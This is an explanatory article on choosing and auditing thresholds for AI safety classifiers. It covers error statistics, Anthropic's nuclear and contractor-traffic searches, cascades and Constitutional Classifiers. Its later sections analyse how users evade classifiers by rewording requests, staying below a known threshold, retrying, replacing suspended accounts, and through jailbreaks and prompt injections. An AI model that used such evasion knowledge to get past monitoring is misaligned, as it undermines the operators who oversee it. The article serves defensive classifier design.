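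Comparing two classifiers on the same harmful cases is somewhat easier, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. Even so, if one classifier catches every case that the other does and five more, the difference just fails the usual 5% significance test, while a difference of six would pass.

### A nuclear classifier with no false positives in testing

In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and had an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

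According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test set had more than 300 prompts, all synthetic to protect users' privacy. The published miss rate was 5.2% and the overall error rate was 3.8%. If every error was a miss, the share of harmful prompts $h$ satisfies $0.052h = 0.038$, so $h$ is about 73%. With 300 prompts, that leaves about 81 harmless ones.

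By the rule of three, zero false flags in 81 prompts is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 3.6%. That rate would produce 360,000 false flags a day at the invented service. The detection rate is better supported, with an interval of roughly 91% to 97%. Both calculations assume that nobody used the test prompts to improve the classifier. Anthropic describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement. If the final figures came from prompts used in earlier rounds, they are probably too favourable.

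Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of its live traffic, where it raised false flags. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice but gives no error rates for live traffic.

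A larger synthetic test would have tightened the 3.6% bound, but it might still have included no prompts resembling the news conversations. Anthropic says its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless content, while real conversations often fell in between.

The two error rates are also easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because the story first described a 5.2% figure as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, when it was the share of harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

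### Setting a threshold with a safety margin

An operator with a false positive budget has to choose a threshold from a sample, so chance affects that choice too. A threshold that lets ten of 10,000 harmless exchanges score above it meets a budget of 0.1% on the sample, but its true false positive rate is above 0.1% about 58% of the time.

In 2018, Tong, Feng and Li published a method that adds the necessary margin. They called it the umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses a budget $\alpha$ and the largest acceptable chance $\delta$ of breaking it, and then does the following:

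1. Set aside $n$ harmless exchanges that played no part in training, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank $k$, calculate the chance that a threshold at the $k$-th score would break the budget.
4. Choose the lowest rank for which this chance is at most $\delta$, and flag only exchanges that score above it.

The chance in step 3 is

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

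The formula comes from comparing the $k$-th score with the ideal threshold, which exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless traffic exceeds. The $k$-th score is too low a threshold only if at least $k$ of the sampled scores fall below the ideal one. Each sampled score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the formula is the binomial probability that at least $k$ of them do. It holds for any distribution of scores.

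The table gives the results for a budget of 0.1% and a 5% chance of breaking it.

| Harmless exchanges set aside | Number allowed above the threshold | Average true false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 947 | 0.095% |

With fewer than 2,995 exchanges, even the highest score in the sample is too risky a threshold. A clean test has the same minimum, because $v(n) = (1-\alpha)^n$. With 10,000 exchanges, the operator can get the guarantee, but it uses only half of its budget on average and gives up some detection. A large service can score a million exchanges and lose almost no detection.

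The 5% applies to each threshold separately. If an operator sets thresholds for 20 kinds of harm from independent samples, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget can be as high as 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the operator needs a $\delta$ of 0.25% for each threshold, which requires at least 5,989 harmless exchanges per threshold.

The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, but it can become useless. If too many harmless exchanges share the maximum score, the algorithm will set the threshold at that score and the classifier will flag nothing.

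### Exchanges from the same user

The binomial formula assumes that sampled scores are independent, which is wrong if a sample contains many exchanges from the same people. For example, a virology teacher might send 100 similar questions, and a classifier that flags one of them will probably flag most of the others.

Suppose 100,000 harmless exchanges come from 1,000 users, each of whom sent 100 nearly identical ones. The sample is equivalent to about 1,000 independent exchanges, which is too few to guarantee a rate of 0.1%. When each user's exchanges are less alike, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent exchanges as the sample size divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of exchanges per user and $\rho$ is the correlation between flags on two exchanges from the same user. With 100 exchanges per user and a correlation of 0.2, the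 sample of 100,000 is equivalent to about 4,800.

Taking one exchange from each user removes the dependence, but it underweights heavy users if the budget applies to exchanges. A random sample of all exchanges gives them the right weight and accurately represents the traffic it came from, even when one large customer dominates. If that customer's requests change the next week, the threshold may no longer fit. Sampling over several weeks reduces this risk.

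### Thresholds carried over to new data

A threshold can become unreliable when an operator's traffic changes, however large the sample used to set it. Weng, Li and Martin measured this with seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026). They asked each model whether content was safe or unsafe and used the probability it gave the "unsafe" label as the score.

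They set thresholds on 8,109 training examples from UnsafeBench, an image benchmark, to catch as much unsafe content as possible with a false positive rate of at most 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to separate UnsafeBench test examples and to HoliSafe-Bench, whose examples each pair an image with a written query. Each model received its instructions in 15 different wordings, so there were several ways to compute a score. The table averages the results over the seven models.

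| Score | False positives, UnsafeBench test | Detection, UnsafeBench test | False positives, HoliSafe-Bench | Detection, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Wording with the best probabilities in training | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Wording with the best detection at 5% in training | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The small overshoot on UnsafeBench could easily be chance. The test set has about 1,260 safe examples, so if a classifier's true false-flag rate were exactly 5%, the measured rate would typically be off by 0.6 percentage points. The thresholds also had no safety margin. With roughly 4,840 safe training examples, the umbrella algorithm would have allowed only 216 false flags, or 4.5%, which would have offset part of the overshoot.

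Chance can't explain a rise to more than 16%. The models gave higher scores to safe content in the second benchmark, so a threshold with a margin of half a percentage point would have failed too. But moving from images alone to images with queries is a large change, and a service's traffic may change less from month to month.

Weng and colleagues calibrated the average score on the UnsafeBench training data. This reduced its calibration error on HoliSafe-Bench from 0.163 to 0.097 but did not help with false positives, whose rate there was still 17.4%. This result is expected in theory when the threshold is set by a budget.

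Rewording the guard's instructions can also shift its scores. Across the 15 wordings, the standard deviation of a single input's score averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An operator that rewrites a guard's prompt should therefore set the threshold again, even if the new prompt asks for the same judgement.

A change in the false positive rate is easy to notice. The hypothetical service expects about 10,090 flags a day, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 100. A day with 11,000 flags therefore means something has changed, though someone must read a sample to learn whether the extra flags are correct. The operator can then reset the threshold using recent traffic, which should represent what the service now receives better than a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. But a fall in the detection rate, for instance because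 users have learned to disguise their requests, might not noticeably change the number of flags.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

At the lower threshold, the invented service's ten daily misses are about one in a million unflagged exchanges. If reviewers read 3 million unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the operator would know only that the service probably misses no more than ten a day. At five minutes per exchange, this would take about 31,000 eight-hour shifts.

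For a more efficient audit, the operator can divide unflagged traffic into bands by score and have reviewers read a larger share of the higher-scoring bands. The operator then weights each miss by one divided by its chance of selection, so if reviewers read a tenth of a band, each miss they find there counts as ten. The weighted total is correct on average, whatever shares the operator chooses, as long as every exchange has some chance of selection.

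Suppose the ten daily misses fall into three bands, and reviewers can read 10,000 exchanges from each.

| Band of unflagged traffic | Exchanges | Actual misses | Weight of each miss found | Misses reviewers would find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Lowest scores | 9.88 million | 2 | 988 | 0.002 |

A random sample of 30,000 exchanges would contain a miss only about 3% of the time, while this audit finds all five misses near the threshold. This is useful to an operator who wants new training examples or is considering whether to lower the threshold slightly.

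The audit is much less useful for estimating the total number of misses. Its standard error is about 45 misses, compared with 58 for the random sample, and nearly all of it comes from the two misses in the lowest band. Reviewers will almost certainly find neither. If they read 10,000 exchanges from that band and find no misses, the upper limit from the rule of three is still nearly 3,000 for the band.

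Moving more of the labels to the lowest band helps a little. The most precise split gives each band labels in proportion to the square root of the product of its size and its number of misses. This would put about 85% of the labels in the lowest band and cut the standard error to 30, still three times the number the operator wants to measure. Score-based audits give precise totals only when very low scores rule out harm, and the audit is too small to check whether they do.

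### Learning a threshold when only checked cases have labels

An operator that labels only flagged exchanges can tell when its threshold is too low, because nearly all of the lowest-scoring flags will be harmless, but it has no direct way to tell when the threshold is too high. If it uses this evidence to adjust the threshold, it may keep raising it without seeing the harmful exchanges it then misses.

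Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, studied a medical version of the problem. Patients arrive one at a time, and a hospital can either test each patient to find out whether they are ill or rely on a prediction. The hospital wants to use as few tests as possible while keeping its share of wrong diagnoses below a limit at all times, with high probability.

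If the hospital knew every patient's risk, it should test the patients whose risk is closest to 50% and predict the rest. A prediction for a patient whose log-odds of illness are $z$ is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|z|})$, so testing the most uncertain patients prevents the most errors per test. Since the hospital doesn't know the risks, the proposed algorithm estimates them from the tested patients and sets a cautious threshold for testing. The number of extra tests it needs, compared with a hospital that knew the risks, grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so 100 times as many patients require about ten times as many extra tests.

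This guarantee doesn't cover rare harm, because the model restricts log-odds to between −1 and 1, which puts every patient's risk between 27% and 73%. A limit on total errors would also be pointless at the invented service, where calling every exchange harmless is wrong only 0.001% of the time. The operator would instead have to limit the share of harmful exchanges missed.

The hospital can also learn about untested patients from tested ones, because a single logistic formula describes everyone's risk. But a formula that fits exchanges near the threshold may not hold for a disguised harmful request with a very low score, so an operator still has to check some low-scoring exchanges at random, even though these checks rarely find harmful ones.

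### When the grader makes mistakes

Operators can speed up labelling by using a language model as a grader, but its false positives can far outnumber the harmful cases. Suppose a grader correctly labels every harmful exchange but also labels 1% of harmless ones as harmful. On a day's traffic at the invented service, it would correctly label 100 exchanges as harmful and wrongly label about 100,000.

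If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the grader's, measuring it against these labels would greatly understate its detection rate. The classifier flags 90 of the truly harmful exchanges and about 100 of the 100,000 mislabelled ones, so its measured detection rate would be 190 out of 100,100, or 0.19%, when the true rate is 90%. If both systems wrongly flag the same innocent chemistry questions, the measured rate would be higher because those shared errors would count as correct detections.

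Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $s$ be the grader's detection rate, $g$ its false positive rate and $q$ the share of exchanges that it labels harmful. These labels come from a share $\pi$ of truly harmful exchanges and a share $1-\pi$ of harmless ones, so

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi) g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q-g}{s-g}$$

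The correction is exact if the operator knows $s$ and $g$ exactly, but in practice the operator has to estimate them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful exchanges, and the operator believes the grader's false positive rate is 1% when it is 1.1%.

| True share of harmful exchanges | Corrected estimate | Estimate divided by true share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 1.02 |
| 0.9% (flags at the lower threshold) | 1.0% | 1.1 |
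| 0.1% | 0.21% | 2.1 |
| 0.001% (all traffic) | 0.11% | 113 |

If the true false positive rate were 0.9% instead, the estimate for all traffic would be negative. The correction subtracts $g$ from $q$, and the two are almost equal when harm is much rarer than the grader's mistakes. To get a standard error as small as the base rate, the operator would have to measure the grader's false positive rate on about 125 million exchanges known to be harmless.

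The correction is more practical for estimating precision, because harmful exchanges are far more common among flags than in traffic as a whole. But the operator must also measure the grader's error rates on flagged exchanges, because a grader that mislabels 1% of ordinary traffic may mislabel a larger share of the harmless exchanges that a classifier has flagged.

### Anthropic's search of contractor exchanges

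A grader can be strict enough to keep false positives rare, as Anthropic's search of 133 million contractor exchanges shows. Anthropic needed the search because the setting that stopped its biology classifiers from blocking anything also stopped them from logging their flags, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every message the contractors had sent, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It flagged only about one transcript per 111,000 exchanges, so its false positive rate was probably around a thousand times lower than 1%.

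Staff read the 62 unexplained transcripts and a random sample of 30 of the 378 from red-teaming. They found no clear misuse in either group, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The sample of 30 is weak evidence about the other 348 because, at 95% confidence, there could still be up to about 34 cases of real misuse among the 378.

The search's detection rate matters more. If Sonnet 5 would have caught 90% of real misuse, finding none means there were at most about three cases, again with 95% confidence. The limit rises to six if it would have caught half and to 30 if only a tenth. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic gives a detection rate or describes any check of unflagged transcripts. If Sonnet 5 read only the contractors' messages, it could also have missed coded requests whose meaning was clear only from the reply.

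Anthropic could estimate the detection rate by counting how many of its red-teamers' dangerous biology conversations the search flagged and how many it missed. This estimate might be too high for real misuse, because a contractor trying to hide a weapons project would probably write less openly than a red-teamer with permission to ask.

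## Thresholds when people adapt to the classifier

People who want harmful replies have a reason to adapt to the classifier. They may reword their requests, which lowers the scores of harmful exchanges. They may give up or come in larger numbers, which changes the base rate. They may also keep trying after a refusal, so their attempts aren't independent draws from the day's traffic. Any of these changes can mean that a threshold that suited last month's data is wrong once the operator deploys it.

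### A base rate that depends on the threshold

An inspection game is a simple model in which one side decides how closely to check and the other decides whether to break a rule. Suppose a person gains $G$ from a harmful reply that gets through and loses $L$ if the system flags the attempt, perhaps because the operator closes their account. At a detection rate of $d$, the average payoff from an attempt is $(1-d)G - dL$. Misuse stops paying when

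$$d > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the gain is four times the penalty, the detection rate must exceed 80% to deter the person. At the invented service, the lower threshold (90% detection) would deter them, but the higher one (70%) would not. If a flag leads only to a refusal and carries no penalty, no detection rate below 100% deters them.

Suppose 100 harmful exchanges a day come from people who would try at any threshold. People whose gain is four times their penalty would send another 900 a day, but only if they expected a net gain. The operator considers a miss as bad as 200 false flags. It can also choose a middle threshold with 82% detection and a 0.04% false positive rate. The table gives daily losses in units of one false flag.

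| | Higher threshold | Middle threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| False flags | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost with 100 harmful exchanges | 7,000 | 7,600 | 12,000 |
| Cost with 1,000 harmful exchanges | 61,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful exchanges once people respond | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost once people respond | 61,000 | 7,600 | 12,000 |

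An operator using the lower threshold sees 100 harmful exchanges a day and calculates that the higher threshold would cut its costs from 12,000 to 7,000. After it switches, harmful exchanges increase by 900 a day and the cost rises to 61,000. The next month, it recalculates with the new base rate and returns to the lower threshold. Misuse then falls, and the cycle repeats. The middle threshold is the best of the three in the long run, but the operator never chooses it because it isn't the best at either month's base rate.

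*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compares decision theory and game theory as ways to configure fraud-detection software. Decision theory, like the cost rule described earlier, takes the probability of fraud as given, while game theory assumes that fraudsters respond to the software's settings. Firms usually had lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often made the software too strict or too lax. The exception was when both sides moved at once and the two approaches recommended similar settings, in which case decision theory did as well or better.

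The comparison fits AI services worst in its assumptions about what the operator knows. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concede that using game theory requires estimates of what each user could gain or lose, which are harder to obtain than the probability of fraud. An AI company would have to estimate what a harmful reply is worth to people as different as a bored teenager and someone building a weapon.

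Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, reply that decision analysis can handle strategic behaviour just as well in many settings. In the example above, an operator using ordinary cost minimisation does choose the middle threshold if it uses the base rate it expects at each threshold. The operator still has to estimate how people will respond, for instance by changing the threshold for a while and counting the flagged items that are confirmed harmful.

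Replaying last month's traffic through a new threshold can't show how well it would work once users adapt to it, because last month's users were responding to the old one. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) proposes a performance measure that compares a series of classifiers with the best single classifier in hindsight, accounting for how people would have changed their behavior in response to that classifier.

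How quickly people adapt also matters. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the usual models assume people adapt instantly. It also describes work in which they take time to adapt and the outcome depends on whether the decision-maker acts proactively or reactively. If people take time to adapt, a two-week trial of a laxer threshold could look harmless just because few of them have noticed the change yet.

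Deterrence also requires the operator to keep its policy even when it starts to look wasteful. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, a study of insurance fraud, finds that the best policy refers claims with certain warning signs to investigators. This policy works partly by deterring fraud, and it deters fraud only if the insurer commits to it. At the invented service, a low count of harmful exchanges could mean that the threshold is stricter than necessary or that it is working.

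A fixed base rate may be a reasonable assumption for messages about suicide, because there is little reason to expect people in distress to send fewer of them when a classifier becomes stricter.

### Classifiers that anticipate a response

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The simulated spammer knew how the filter worked and altered a message whenever the cheapest change that would get it through cost less than the gain from delivery.

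A filter that expects this can work backwards from the message it receives. Let $A(x)$ be the message the spammer would send in place of an original $x$. The probability of seeing a message $x'$ among altered spam is then

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The filter uses this probability in Bayes' rule instead of the original one. This changes its likelihood ratios, so it can also change how the filter ranks messages, which moving a threshold cannot do.

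Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipates the spammer's changes, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones and penalising a false positive ten times as heavily as a miss. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. The anticipating filter missed 93 and wrongly flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could make a different set of changes, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

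These results depend on the assumption that both sides know each other's costs and options. The improved filter in effect had a complete description of what the spammer would do. An AI company has no such description of its users, who can respond in ways it hasn't considered. The model also holds the amount of spam constant, so it leaves out deterrence.

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied a decision-maker who publishes a classifier in advance. People then change their inputs if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort of changing. In one class of cases, each input has a difficulty score, and moving to a higher-scoring input takes effort equal to the difference in scores. The best classifier is then a threshold on that score, set higher than it would be if people didn't change their inputs.

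In one example, a school uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success. Suppose the school wants to admit households that originally owned at least 50 books, and households would buy up to 20 more to get a place. The school should then require about 70. This keeps out most households that started with fewer than 50, but a household that started with 55, which the school wants to admit, now has to buy 15 more. A stricter safety classifier can likewise make harmless users reword ordinary questions.

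With more general costs, finding a near-optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Hardt and colleagues still report that their method beat a standard classifier on real review spam, even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was rough and the spammers gamed the classifier only a little.

The assumption that fits AI services worst is that both sides know how hard it is to change an input. Rewording a request may take almost no effort, and if everyone can easily reword a request until it is accepted, no threshold on wording will separate the classes. Hardt and colleagues' discussion of spam suggests a partial remedy. Spammers can't remove a link to malware without defeating the purpose of the message. A safety classifier should similarly be harder to game if it scores what the person needs, such as the dangerous content of a reply, instead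 of the tone of the request.

### Random and secret thresholds

People who know a fixed threshold and can control their scores can avoid being flagged by staying just below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) studies a defender who picks a threshold at random from several. An attacker who aims just below the highest threshold risks detection whenever the defender uses a lower one, so a weaker attack may be the better choice.

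They calculated the benefit for network intrusion detectors. When the defender announced the probabilities in advance, its costs were 5% to 20% lower than with the best fixed threshold, with an average saving of 15%. When both sides chose at the same time, the average saving was 9%. These figures come from measured ROC curves and assumed costs, not from tests with live attackers.

The detectors also raised false flags at far higher rates than an AI service would accept. In one example, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flagged almost 80% of harmless events. Used that often, this threshold alone would give the invented service an average of about a million false flags a day.

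Randomising the threshold performs worse than keeping it fixed when people don't adapt. If the invented service used its lower and higher thresholds half the time each, it would detect 80% of harmful exchanges with a 0.055% false positive rate, compared with 82% and 0.04% for the middle threshold. Randomising therefore helps only if enough people aim just below a known threshold to offset this loss. Two users can also get different treatment for the same question, which is hard to defend on appeal.

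If the operator draws a new random threshold for every exchange, a persistent user gets a new chance at the laxest one each time. Keeping each draw for a week, or assigning each account a lasting one, avoids this. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) note that most security games have an equilibrium with random strategies, but that finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims was still an open problem.

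Secrecy is a simpler way to keep people from aiming just below the threshold, but Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution" because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. They can learn something from every visible refusal, and much less from silent logging. Secrecy may still slow people down, and it has little downside for the operator as long as protection doesn't depend on it.

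But hiding everything would weaken deterrence, because people who don't know that detection is likely have less reason to stay away. An operator can publish its overall detection rate and penalties while keeping the threshold private.

### Repeated attempts and account suspensions

A detection rate describes one attempt. If a classifier detects each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

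$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If an account is suspended at its first flag, a second miss requires the first two attempts to get through, a third requires the first three, and so on. The expected number of misses per account is therefore $0.05 + 0.05^2 + 0.05^3 + \dots$, or about 0.05. Without suspensions, 20 attempts produce one miss on average.

This assumes that a suspended person doesn't return. If they open a new account after each suspension, they can still make 20 attempts, and the chance of at least one miss is 64% again. Suspension then serves mainly as a penalty. On average, the person loses 19 accounts before one attempt succeeds, so misuse is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the cost of replacing an account. The inspection game gives the same figure, since $19/(19+1)$ is 95%. Making accounts harder to replace, for example by requiring a payment method, strengthens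 deterrence without adding false flags, but it inconveniences everyone.

Errors may also be correlated across a person's attempts. In the extreme case, the classifier detects every attempt by 95% of people and no attempt by the other 5%, because they make a kind of request that it misses. The table compares the two cases for a person who makes 20 attempts, or fewer if they are suspended and don't get a new account.

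| | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one miss, no suspensions | 64% | 5% |
| Expected misses, no suspensions | 1 | 1 |
| Expected misses, suspension at the first flag | 0.05 | 1 |
| Expected misses, suspension but new accounts | 1 | 1 |

Correlated errors make a lucky success less likely but remove the benefit of suspensions, because the people who get through never trigger a flag. Real errors lie somewhere between the two columns, and they can become more correlated over time if people share the blind spots they find. People can find even small blind spots with enough attempts, as in the tests of Anthropic's classifiers described earlier.

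Suspending accounts at the first flag would also suspend too many ordinary users. At a 0.1% false positive rate, a harmless person who sends 1,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. An operator that wants to suspend accounts automatically needs a much higher threshold for suspensions than for refusals, or evidence from more than one exchange.

### Detection of unfamiliar attacks

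Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how well detectors perform on attacks unlike those in their training data. They studied jailbreaks, meant to bypass a model's safeguards, and prompt injections, meant to override the instructions a system has given its model.

They trained detectors on 694 examples, used 149 to choose a threshold and tested on another 149. They then applied the same threshold to three unfamiliar test sets, each half attacks and half harmless text. They repeated this with three random splits of the familiar data. The table shows average results for DeBERTa, a small language model they fine-tuned as a detector.

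| Test set | Examples | Accuracy at the fixed threshold | Detection at a 1% false positive rate | Detection at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources | 149 | 95% | 74% | 94% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 768 | 76% | 34% | 52% |
| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 678 | 75% | 35% | 60% |
| Large injection benchmark | 3,986 | 67% | 10% | 29% |

Only the accuracy column uses the fixed threshold. Akinrele and Gowda read the detection rates from each test set's own ROC curve, which amounts to resetting the threshold for each set using its labels. Detection still fell from 74% to as little as 10%, so the losses come from the classifier ranking examples less accurately, which moving the threshold can't fix.

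The 74% is imprecise because the familiar test set has only 40 harmless examples, so a 1% false positive rate there allows no false positives. The largest benchmark has 1,993 harmless examples, so its figure of 10% is more reliable.

The study changed the harmless text as well as the attacks, and none of the attacks were adapted to the detectors. It therefore measures performance on unfamiliar material, not against people who adapt. Someone who can see a detector's decisions and adjust to them could reduce its performance more than the study found.

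### Responding to a new kind of attack

When an operator learns of a new attack, lowering the threshold is the quickest response because it requires no training, but it can add many false positives. On the large injection benchmark, allowing a 10% false positive rate instead of 1% raised DeBERTa's detection rate from 10% to 45%. At the invented service, a 10% false positive rate would mean a million false flags a day, and more than half of such attacks would still get through. Lowering the threshold works better when the new attacks score just below the current one.

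Retraining can improve the classifier's ranking itself. In 2024, Peng and colleagues took one example of each attack strategy, used a language model to generate many similar attacks, and fine-tuned a classifier on them. This cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed more from them by a factor of more than 15.

That method depends on somebody noticing the first example, which is hard if the attack gets a low score and nobody reviews it. Its weaker result on the second set also suggests that generated variations cover attacks similar to the original better than new kinds of attack. Akinrele and Gowda's more recent results are consistent with this. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf prompt injection detector, detected 33% of attacks on the large benchmark at a 5% false positive rate, slightly more than DeBERTa. But when attacks were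 mixed with harmless look-alikes, it detected only 0.3% of the attacks at the same false positive rate.

Oversampling old attacks doesn't fill such gaps, because copies add no new content and SMOTE only adds points between old attacks. If a new attack uses content found in none of the old ones, that content's likelihood ratio in the training data is 0, however often developers repeat the old attacks. A real classifier may still generalise to the new attack, but repeating old ones does little to help.

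Giving extra weight to newly observed cases changes the mix of content within the harmful class. Suppose the developers have 1,000 old attacks and 10 new ones, and think the new kind now makes up half of all harmful traffic. Counting each new case 100 times would match that share, but it would also give each new case 5% of the harmful class's total weight, so one unusual example could distort the classifier. Generating varied examples from the new cases spreads that weight over more examples.

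Developers should keep the old attacks in the training set too. When Dalvi and colleagues had their spammer and filter adapt to each other in repeated turns, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Each time the spammer abandoned a tactic, the next filter stopped associating it with spam, and the tactic became useful again.

Combining evidence by account can help when single exchanges are ambiguous. Suppose each account at the invented service sends 100 exchanges a month, and for one account in 10,000, five of those exchanges are harmful. The classifier runs at the lower threshold, and its errors are independent. The operator acts against an account once that account has a given number of flags.

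| Flags required | Misusing accounts caught | Harmless accounts caught | Share of actions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.46% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.015% | 40% |

Requiring three flags instead of one catches almost as many misusing accounts and, if false flags fall at random, about 1/600 as many harmless ones. But false flags tend to fall on the same people. Suppose one harmless account in 1,000 belongs to someone like a virology teacher, and the classifier flags 10% of that person's exchanges. Such accounts produce only a tenth of all false flags, but nearly every one reaches three flags in a month, which lowers the share of actions that are correct from 40% to about 8%. The operator should read the flagged exchanges before suspending anyone, because three flags on similar questions are much weaker evidence than three on different ones.

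Evidence gathered across an account's exchanges is most useful against persistent misuse in which each exchange does limited harm. It stays weak if a person divides their requests among many accounts. It arrives too late if one harmful reply can do serious damage, so in that case the operator has to rely on the classifier's decision about each exchange.

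## Thresholds in deployed systems with several stages

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so AI companies often screen traffic with a small, fast classifier and escalate only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate one. Such a cascade has at least two thresholds. The screening threshold limits how much harm the system can catch, because exchanges that score below it never reach the second classifier. The final threshold controls most of the false positives.

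### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let $d_1$ and $f_1$ be the shares of harmful and harmless exchanges that the screening classifier escalates. Let $d_2$ and $f_2$ be the shares of those escalated exchanges that the final classifier flags. An exchange needs to pass both thresholds to be flagged, so

$$d = d_1 d_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Suppose the hypothetical service's screening classifier escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the final classifier flags 92% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The cascade then catches 90 harmful exchanges a day and raises about 10,000 false flags. Both totals match those of the single classifier at its lower threshold, but the expensive final classifier processes only about 500,000 exchanges a day instead of 10 million.

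The next table varies the screening threshold, again with invented figures.

| Harmless exchanges escalated per day | Harmful exchanges escalated | Caught if the final classifier flags 92% of them | Caught if it flags all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80 | 74 | 80 |
| 500,000 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 91 | 99 |

With the strictest screening, even a perfect final classifier misses 20 harmful exchanges a day because the screening doesn't escalate them. Loosening the screening to escalate a million exchanges instead of 500,000 doubles the final classifier's work and catches about one more harmful exchange.

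False positives depend mainly on the final threshold. A cascade can't flag more harmless traffic than its final classifier would flag alone, so an operator who sets that classifier to a 0.1% false positive rate on all traffic will stay within 0.1% however loose the screening is. Multiplying that 0.1% by the 5% escalation rate gives an estimate of 500 false flags a day, which is probably too low because harmless exchanges that score high on one classifier often score high on the other. If the screening stage escalates everything the final classifier would wrongly flag, the final classifier flags 2% of the harmless exchanges it receives, and the daily total is still 10,000.

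A cascade detects more harmful exchanges when its classifiers make the same errors. If each classifier alone would catch 95% of harmful exchanges, the cascade catches 95% when both miss the same ones, 90.25% when their misses are independent, and 90% when they never miss the same one. However, when the classifiers make the same errors, the screening does little to reduce false positives.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

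Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, scored requests and replies separately. Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared this approach with three successors: a single classifier for the whole exchange, a two-stage cascade, and a production system that screens traffic with a linear probe.

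The researchers set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. The final classifier in the two-stage cascade met the same error budget when run alone. For the cascade's screening stage, the researchers instead set the threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This threshold sent about 10% of traffic to the final classifier.

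The screening classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the final one. Screening all traffic and escalating 10% of it therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the final classifier on everything. Screening accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, so escalating less would have saved little. Saving more required a screening classifier that used less compute, such as a linear probe, which uses almost none.

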